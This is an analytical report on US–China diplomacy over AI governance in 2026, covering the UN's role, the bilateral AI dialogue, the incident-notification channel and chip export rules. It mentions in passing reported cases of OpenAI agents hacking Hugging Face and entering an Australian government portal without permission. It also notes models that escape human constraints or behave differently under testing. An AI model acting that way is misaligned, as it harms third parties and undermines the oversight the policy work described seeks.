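Chinese officials say countries should make global rules for AI chiefly through the United Nations, which they call the "main channel" (主渠道). Sun Xiaobo argued in Xi'an that the UN is the most universal and representative international organization, so rules made there can claim general acceptance. The UN also gives developing countries a voice, according to Sun, and China wants all countries to participate, make decisions and benefit equally. Sun named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments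 meet, and the International Scientific Panel on AI as important UN platforms.

The position suits China's interests as well as its principles. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. Assembly resolutions like those of 2024 aren't binding, so China can support the UN's role without accepting any limit on its own companies or armed forces.

Calling the UN the main channel leaves room for others, including a dialogue with Washington. On the most natural reading, two governments may discuss dangers that arise between them, compare their experience, and warn each other of accidents, but they should leave global rules to the UN, where all countries are represented. Sun did not spell out this division, but it is consistent with Mao's statement in June that AI should not belong to major countries.

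WAICO is harder than the dialogue to reconcile with China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. A reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, asked Lin how WAICO would relate to the UN's work in this area. Lin replied that China was committed to governance "under the UN framework" and would follow the purposes of the UN Charter. He said that WAICO's members would coordinate "governance rules and technical standards", which is much of what the main channel is supposed to do, but he did not say that WAICO would belong to the UN or report to it.

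An American critic could fairly say that Beijing objects to small groups of countries only when another country leads them. China would reply that WAICO is open to every country, as Mao had said in June, and that Guterres attended the signing. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of exclusion, but it remains unclear what happens if WAICO and the UN adopt different standards.

### A slow summer

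The period Bessent had given for the first talks ended a week before Xi's speech, and relations were getting worse. On 16 July Trump declassified intelligence that he said showed Chinese interference in American elections. Lin called this a "serious smear" the next day. When the Associated Press asked whether it would affect Xi's expected September visit to the United States, Lin told Washington to act "in ways conducive to China-U.S. relations".

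Later in July, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke by video for more than an hour with He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic talks with the United States. In a written statement quoted in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, Bessent said he had pressed the vice premier on rare earths and farm purchases, and that they had discussed the new boards of trade and investment. The statement does not mention the overdue AI dialogue. An unnamed source complained that China kept adding measures that created "new risks for U.S. firms". The same week, the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters.

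Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in her essay on the coming talks that the two governments needed to move quickly for the restarted dialogue to succeed. She was encouraged that leading developers in both countries were talking more openly about safety. Her examples were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, another Chinese AI company.

The disputes over elections, trade and copied models are a plausible reason for the delay. A more mundane explanation is that officials were waiting for the economic teams' next in-person meeting, which was bound to take place before Xi's visit. The talks took place at that meeting, which gives this explanation some support but does not rule out the first.

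The weeks before the meeting were tense. On 8 September, American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of AI theft and said it probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's leaders and state-backed media dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering" meant to keep America ahead. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

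### The talks in New York

He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer on 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. The next day, Xinhua described the meeting as a round of "candid, in-depth and constructive" economic and trade consultations. *China Daily* ran Xinhua's report under a headline about AI, but the report mentioned AI only in its last sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The report did not give the topics, participants or results of those dialogues.

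Even so, the report partly answered a question Guo had left open in May: which part of the Chinese government would lead. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America had been in charge in 2024, but now the vice premier who negotiates tariffs was handling the subject. This matches Ambassador Xie's speech in June, in which he grouped the AI dialogue with the boards of trade and investment.

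The advantage of this arrangement is that He and Bessent can make commitments that a department head cannot. But it also puts AI safety in the same talks as rare earths and soybeans, and either side could be tempted to trade one for another. Xinhua named no technical officials, though some may well have attended.

China's state radio later described the New York talks as the "first dialogue" (首次对话) on AI under the economic and trade consultations. The Chinese wording can mean the first such dialogue ever or only the first in that setting. If the broadcaster meant the first ever, it omitted the 2024 Geneva meeting, as the *People's Daily* commentary had done in June.

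Bessent again supplied the detail, telling reporters that the dialogue had been established and might meet again in two months, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, and Xinhua's report did not mention the proposal.

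The analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed for Singapore's *Straits Times* mostly welcomed the idea. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He saw merit in it because the two governments would only have to admit that they share vulnerabilities, without first trusting each other. He wanted named points of contact, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures, so that each side could establish facts and intentions in time to avoid misjudging the other.

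George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, called the meeting a success because both sides had agreed to keep talking. He thought harder subjects such as AI weapons and the copying of models could come later, once the two sides trusted each other more. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, agreed that the two governments could easily set up a notification system but doubted they would use it well. He also pointed out that the plan had no role for private companies, which would go on "pressing for an advantage".

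### What Xi told Trump

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. In talks with Trump the next day, he said the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", in ChinaTechNews's translation of a report by the state broadcaster.

This was the closest a senior Chinese text had come to the purpose Bessent described in May. Xi did not mention terrorists, criminals or any other non-state actors, so he did not adopt Bessent's limit, and "misuse" can also cover actions by governments, including the American one. But he named a danger that he wanted the two countries to work on together, which neither Guo in May nor Xie in June had done. Sun Xiaobo had already used nearly the same words in August.

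On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit a few hours later, at 11:29 that night. By a little after four the next afternoon in China, about four and a half hours after the fact sheet went online, the Chinese business magazine Caixin was carrying Beijing's list of outcomes.

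### The two texts compared

This time both governments put the AI agreement in writing, and their English versions match almost word for word. The American wording here is from the US fact sheet, as quoted by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is from the English version on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet, as quoted by ChinaTechNews.

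| | White House | State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
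| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, so officials very probably negotiated a common text, or one side worked from the other's draft. Unlike the two accounts of the Geneva meeting, the passages on AI contain no complaint from either side. China left out the UN, as it had in May, and this time also left out development and the wider international community.

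The phrase "risks and benefits" looks like a compromise between Bessent's concern with danger and Guo's emphasis on development. Both the English and Chinese versions put risk first. The phrase barely limits the agenda, because almost anything about AI is either a risk or a benefit.

The small difference over the dialogue's status may reflect how each side counted the New York talks. Bessent had declared the dialogue "established" after those talks, so the White House could report that it already existed, while the Chinese reported an agreement to set it up. Yet both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that both sides counted an earlier one, presumably the one in New York.

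The Chinese version gives the date as November. "By November" would also have allowed October, and some readers could take it to mean before November began. Yonhap thought the reference was to the next expected meeting of the two presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent's "two months" referred to about the same time, so the difference in wording was probably loose drafting, not a disagreement.

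AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese-language list, which CCTV published in full. It comes after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. The list isn't strictly in order of importance, because trade comes fifth, after a sentence recalling that the countries were allies in the Second World War. But anyone reading only the coverage of AI would overestimate its place in the visit. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details".

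The first of the eight points changed the formula under which Beijing places the dialogue, so that the constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability now rests on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". On state radio, Diao Daming of Renmin University said the new words came from principles that China has always held. But "reciprocity" is at least as much Trump's word, and the title of the White House fact sheet includes the phrase "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship". Each government could present the wording as the other's acceptance of its views.

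### "Super intelligence"

The plainest disagreement is over the name of the technology. The White House reported that the two presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's list does not include this agreement and uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, throughout. The State Council's English version and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the news agency's first English bulletin on the outcome, also use the ordinary English term.

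On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in American usage, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". He had been promoting the replacement term for weeks and used it at the United Nations that month.

Xi may have agreed politely in conversation to something his officials saw no reason to write down. He may have agreed only to what Americans would call it in English. Or the White House may have overstated a friendly exchange. The published texts don't show which of these happened, but they do show that Beijing did not adopt the term. Guo still said 人工智能 when he spoke about the dialogue on 28 September.

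The choice of words has little practical effect as long as both sides mean the same thing. Trump plainly uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so nobody is likely to take the phrase "super intelligence incidents" literally. A literal reading could matter a little for the incident channel, because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, and there would be no incidents to report until such systems exist.

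### The incident channel

The communication channel for AI incidents was the dialogue's most concrete result so far, and the part about which the two governments published least. It differs from the proposal Bessent had described a few days earlier. He had described a notification system, in which each side would tell the other when something went wrong. The channel the leaders agreed on lets each side do so but, as published, does not require it. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, whereas the agreed text covers "AI incidents" without that limit.

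Neither government defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted this about the fact sheet, and the Chinese list is no clearer. Its word, 事件, can mean any event of some consequence. Several cases from that summer show how much depends on the definition:

- In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Chinese companies publish models there too, but it was an attack by one American company's system on another company.
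- In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. The victim was a third country.
- American officials could call the alleged copying of American models by Chinese companies an AI incident, and Beijing would call the report a smear.

A line meant only for emergencies between the two states would not clearly cover any of these. One meant for early warning would need to cover at least the Hugging Face attack, since the other government would want to know quickly whether it was an accident and whether the agents were still active.

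Neither text names the office that will answer. The economic teams negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry would be an unusual place to report an out-of-control cyberattack. Other candidates are the foreign ministries, the cyber agencies and the armed forces. China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will sign as soon as possible, so incidents involving military AI systems might be reported under that arrangement instead. As Harjani's remark about companies implies, the people who first notice that a model has escaped control will usually work for its developer, not for a government.

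The texts also set no time for a reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, and that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. The precedents between Washington and Beijing are less encouraging. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, though not for lack of a telephone number. Chinese officials may not want to answer before their leaders have decided what to say, and an attack by AI agents could be over by then.

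The channel may still have value. Agreements in principle usually come before procedures, and the two sides had scheduled another meeting in November where they could write some. Sun Chenghao fairly described what was missing: contacts, categories and emergency steps.

### Guo's answer of 28 September

On the Monday after Xi's return, a reporter for a foreign news outlet asked Guo whether China was changing its position on international AI governance, and whether a two-country mechanism was enough of a framework for the whole world. The reporter said that China had long favored multilateral cooperation on AI and a comprehensive approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the United States preferred a limited approach, confined to AI safety and early warning between particular parties. The new mechanism, the reporter said, seemed to reflect American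 thinking more. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, has the fullest version of the question, in Chinese.

Guo replied that China took a constructive and responsible part in global AI governance and kept contributing its own solutions. He said China had "consistently" held that the UN should be the main channel and that the world needed a fair and reasonable system. China was also willing, he said, to stay in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue and other channels. He called this an important path toward AI "for good and for all" and an inherent part of the new relationship with Washington.

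The reply answers the reporter's two questions, but only indirectly. The word "consistently" implies that China has not changed its position, and naming the UN as the main channel implies that the dialogue with Washington is not a sufficient framework. Guo also went further than he had in May by explicitly linking the dialogue to the formula of strategic stability, which gives officials a reason to continue the dialogue when other parts of the relationship are in trouble.

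He did not address the premise that the mechanism was more American than Chinese. There is considerable evidence for it. Bessent had announced the idea of an incident system before any Chinese official mentioned it, the Treasury led the American side from the beginning, and the agreed text omits the UN and development, two subjects that Chinese officials almost always raise.

But the reporter drew the contrast too sharply. Keeping AI under human control is a safety goal, and Xi had made it one of his main points in July. Xiao Qian had proposed better channels for communicating about major AI incidents before Trump arrived in Beijing, so that idea had Chinese supporters too. The text also mentions "benefits" and omits Bessent's protocol against non-state actors and his emphasis on national security. The mechanism's form and most specific element are American, but its stated subject is about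 as broad as Beijing could have wanted.

Chinese outlets treated the premise differently. The Paper put it in the headline, asking whether the dialogue mechanism "reflects more of the American side's thinking". Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) included it but described the reporter as "claiming" it. Xinhua's English report, published more than four hours later, omitted it, and the reporter asks only whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance. Readers who relied on Xinhua would think that Guo had answered the question in full. This was hardly censorship, since Chinese readers of The Paper could see that he had not, but it shows why it helps to find the original question before judging a spokesperson's answer.

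Some Chinese commentators gave the dialogue a larger role than Guo did. On state radio the day before, Diao had predicted it would provide "dual-engine leadership" (双引擎引领) for the global AI agenda. On 1 October a commentary by China Economic Net, a state-run site, called the dialogue a great-power example for global governance and suggested the two countries use it to help build global rules. Both ideas are hard to reconcile with Mao's statement that AI does not belong to major countries. They are also what a smaller country might fear from the talks, and Guo's return to the UN would have reassured it more than a rebuttal of the reporter's premise.

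Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also wanted to keep global rules out of the bilateral talks. Guo thought such rules belonged at the UN, but Kratsios did not want them anywhere. After the summit, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". For the time being, the two governments therefore agreed that their dialogue should stay small.

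## October to early December 2026

### Xie Feng's second *Newsweek* interview

On 30 September, four days after Beijing published the Washington outcomes, *Newsweek* ran another interview with Ambassador Xie Feng. In May he had hoped that AI would become a "new frontier" of cooperation. He now said that the two governments had held "the first AI Dialogue", would hold another round in November, and had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), a *Washington Examiner* report, quotes him as saying that this "proves" AI "can very well become a new frontier".

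The three items amount to one conversation, a second that has been scheduled, and a line of communication with no published procedures. They are good evidence that the two governments will talk about AI, but Xie used them to support a bigger claim about cooperation.

Xie also now called September's talks the first, though in May he had already counted "two rounds". He was probably following the official label. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, had announced a "first dialogue" on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement is accurate with that qualifier, but Xie's shorter version leaves out the 2024 Geneva meeting.

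Ambassador Xie also said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race. He used "guardrails" much as Bessent had in May, to mean limits on AI itself, but he didn't describe any particular guardrail. On this point Xie sounded closer to Bessent than Trump had at the September summit, when Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

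The newest part of the interview was Xie's argument for open models, which anyone can download and run. He pointed out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them. He concluded that openness does "not create insecurity" and that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk".

The example is real and shows that defenders benefit from a capable model they can run themselves, but it doesn't establish the general conclusion. Criminals can download the same model, and its developer can't take it back, which matters a good deal if the dialogue is supposed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent had drawn a different lesson from the same attack, blaming OpenAI's management and saying that the laboratories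 could slow down whenever they liked.

Xie ended the interview with the hope that AI would bring "the dawn of a new era" and not "the dusk of humanity". Russian state-owned Sputnik's Chinese service based its headline on that line and presented cooperation as a way to avert humanity's decline. The line followed a passage about open source, and Xie did not explain how AI might cause such a "dusk".

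### Waiting for the November round

In its September text, China promised another exchange in November but did not say where. Bessent had already told CNBC, after the New York talks, that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's potential risks and how to communicate after an incident. He wanted the two sides to agree on which risks were major, citing out-of-control agents and non-state actors, including in cyberspace. This was broader than his May protocol against non-state actors.

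On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to a report carried by Wallstreetcn, a financial news site, Mao Ning suggested asking "the competent Chinese department". Her answer indicates that the Foreign Ministry no longer ran the dialogue, as it had in 2024. He Yadong had said in September that follow-up work would go through the economic and trade mechanism, so the department she meant was most likely the Commerce Ministry.

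American specialists had modest hopes for the round. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. He proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and then negotiate what each must disclose. Sheehan thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test, could improve safety without binding either country. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports these views sympathetically. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides perceive the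 risks differently and lack the data.

Bessent gave the fullest agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

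At the same event, Xie praised the presidents' exchange of visits and said he hoped to expand cooperation in trade, science and technology, and contacts between people, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong broadcaster. ifeng attributes the plans for Shenzhen to Bessent alone. Once again, an American had described the content of the talks in advance, while the Chinese official spoke only about the relationship as a whole.

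The round was still pending on 17 November, two days before the presidents met, and public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or published its date, delegation or results.

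Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen without publicizing it. Bessent had planned to travel there, and Xinhua gave the New York talks only one sentence. But that sentence appeared the day after the talks, and the Commerce Ministry confirmed them within the week. On the day of the summit, the ministry also announced that a related body, the new board of trade, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. A postponement therefore explains the silence about AI somewhat better than an unpublicized meeting does. If the round was postponed, the two governments missed the only dated commitment in their September agreement.

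It is also uncertain whether the incident channel was working. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an early October program from the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society as saying that he understood the channel to be already in operation. In November, however, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and ifeng reported that he hoped to build it with China. Bessent's account deserves more weight because he negotiated the arrangement.

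### What Xi said in Shenzhen

Xi discussed AI in public on 18 November, a day before seeing Trump, at a business meeting alongside the APEC summit. He asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, and praised the "unicorn companies and large AI models" that had appeared in large numbers. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, does not quote Xi warning about risk in the speech.

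Xi used different words with Trump, whom he met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

In September Xi had asked Trump to join him in guarding against "misuse or malicious use" of AI, meaning harm that people do with it. Human control concerns a different danger, that the AI system itself stops obeying people. Xi had raised this danger with an international audience in Shanghai in July, and now he presented it to Trump as a task for their two countries. This also went well beyond his 2024 nuclear statement with Biden. Bessent had used a similar phrase about human judgment nine days earlier, so by November the two governments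 were describing the purpose of cooperation in closer terms than at any time since May.

Xinhua's report does not mention the AI dialogue, the November round or the incident channel. As with the Lima readout in 2024, the omission doesn't prove that nobody raised them. But the report lists progress on drugs, deportations and telephone fraud, and a successful round of AI talks would have fitted easily into that list. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xinhua does not list the plan's contents, but it would be a natural place for a schedule for the AI dialogue, since Guo Jiakun had called the dialogue an inherent part of that relationship.

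The Foreign Ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's English report omits Trump's call. The ministry could report Trump's preferred term as his own words without adopting it.

On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His stance is hard to reconcile with China's position on the UN, which the Shenzhen text does not repeat.

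### The *Qiushi* essay

Chinese officials dealing with Washington had named very few specific dangers. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was much more explicit. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

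According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. He was comparing it with texts of similar standing, so his claim does not rule out earlier Chinese discussion of the subject. An essay in a party journal is not a government position, but *Qiushi* exists to explain the party's thinking to its officials, and its editors are unlikely to have printed a warning about human survival by accident.

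| Text | Main audience | Dangers named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xie's interview, 30 September | American readers | "Misuse and abuse"; an arms race |
| CCTV's program, early October | Chinese viewers | A threat comparable to nuclear weapons; military errors; agents exceeding their authority |
| Xi's remarks to Trump, 19 November | The US government | "Safety risks"; loss of human control |
| *Qiushi* essay, November | Party officials | Models escaping constraints; an intelligence explosion; a threat to human survival |

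In this small sample, the warnings are more specific in texts for a domestic audience. A CCTV program described the threat from AI as comparable in several respects to that from nuclear weapons, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, as saying that no country wants AI to take over. It also reported that an American military system relying on a chatbot had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, and that officers discovered the error just before acting. The program's main examples of AI going wrong were American, but unlike several official texts since May, it gave a full history of the talks, including Geneva and the nuclear statement in Lima.

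Diplomats have good reasons to be vaguer. If they name a danger in a negotiation, the other side may ask them to do something about it, perhaps by opening a laboratory to inspection. A writer in a party journal doesn't face that risk. The difference could also be smaller than the wording suggests, because "always remains under human control" briefly expresses the same worry about models escaping constraints.

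The *Qiushi* essay fits badly with Beijing's dismissal of similar American warnings as "fearmongering". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in September partly about China winning, so Chinese leaders had a reason to reject his essay whatever they thought of the technology. But the *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards talk of catastrophe as merely an American tactic. It also suggests that Chinese officials could now discuss loss of control in the dialogue without going beyond the party's stated position.

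### The chip rule and the dispute over distillation

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. It requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Because the rule is based on who the data center's customers are rather than who owns the chips, it restricts renting computing time abroad, which earlier rules largely did not.

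Renting had been important to Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, November 2026). That is a worst-case estimate, and a license requirement is not a complete ban. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (*The Washington Sun*).

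Moonshot was also central to the dispute over distillation, because American officials had accused it of the practice in July and again in September. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so tighter limits on chips make it more attractive. American officials who want to preserve the US lead therefore have reason to restrict both chips and distillation.

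*China Daily* cites an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May and about 15 percent earlier in the year. Washington could read the figures as evidence of copying and rented chips, and Beijing could read them as evidence that the controls don't work, but the figures alone can't settle which is right.

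Before November, the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry had both rejected the distillation charges. The Commerce Ministry had also protested in June against American "abuse" of export controls. That objection applies equally to the November rule, which blocks another way to obtain the same chips.

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were much milder. He asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" in trade, according to Xinhua, whose report does not mention chips, data centers or distillation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes "fresh friction" over the American restrictions in the background to the meeting. George Chen, the consultant who had praised the New York talks in September, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

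### Whether Beijing tied the measures to the dialogue

On 12 November, two days after Bessent's speech, the state-run *China Daily* published an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks"). It said Washington's actions contradicted its words because it was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It also told the United States not to politicize technology or divide countries into camps.

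The link was a complaint about consistency, and the summary that accompanied the editorial set no condition for talks. It supported dialogue and preventing misuse, and called for cooperation to come first, competition to stay within limits and differences to remain manageable. Those are three of the four elements in Beijing's definition of strategic stability, so the newspaper had in effect applied to AI the formula for the whole relationship. By that standard, new export restrictions could count as competition beyond those limits, but not as a reason to stop talking. The social media account affiliated with CCTV had been much tougher in August, when it set terms for any "substantive" discussions.

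Officials kept the subjects more separate. In the interview where he celebrated the dialogue, Xie criticized "decoupling" as a source of risk but did not ask Washington to lift any restrictions first. The September talks went ahead 12 days after American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of theft. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on AI on the day the chip rule took effect, though that was Beijing's best opportunity to make the rule a test of the dialogue.

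This separation may be tactical. Beijing had a trade truce to protect until 10 January 2027 and expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so George Chen's advice to begin with easy subjects would appeal to it. Beijing may also have objected in private. A postponed November round would fit either private objections or ordinary scheduling trouble, and neither government has publicly linked a delay to chips.

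The two subjects are harder to separate inside the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry responds to accusations of distillation, objects to export controls, and also reports on the AI dialogue, which is part of the same trade talks. Its negotiators can raise the chip rule at any session without making it a formal condition, and they can offer progress on AI incidents in return for licenses. Washington rejected that kind of exchange, "chips for safety", in 2024. Under the new arrangement, refusing it would be up to Bessent and Greer, who are also seeking soybean sales to China.
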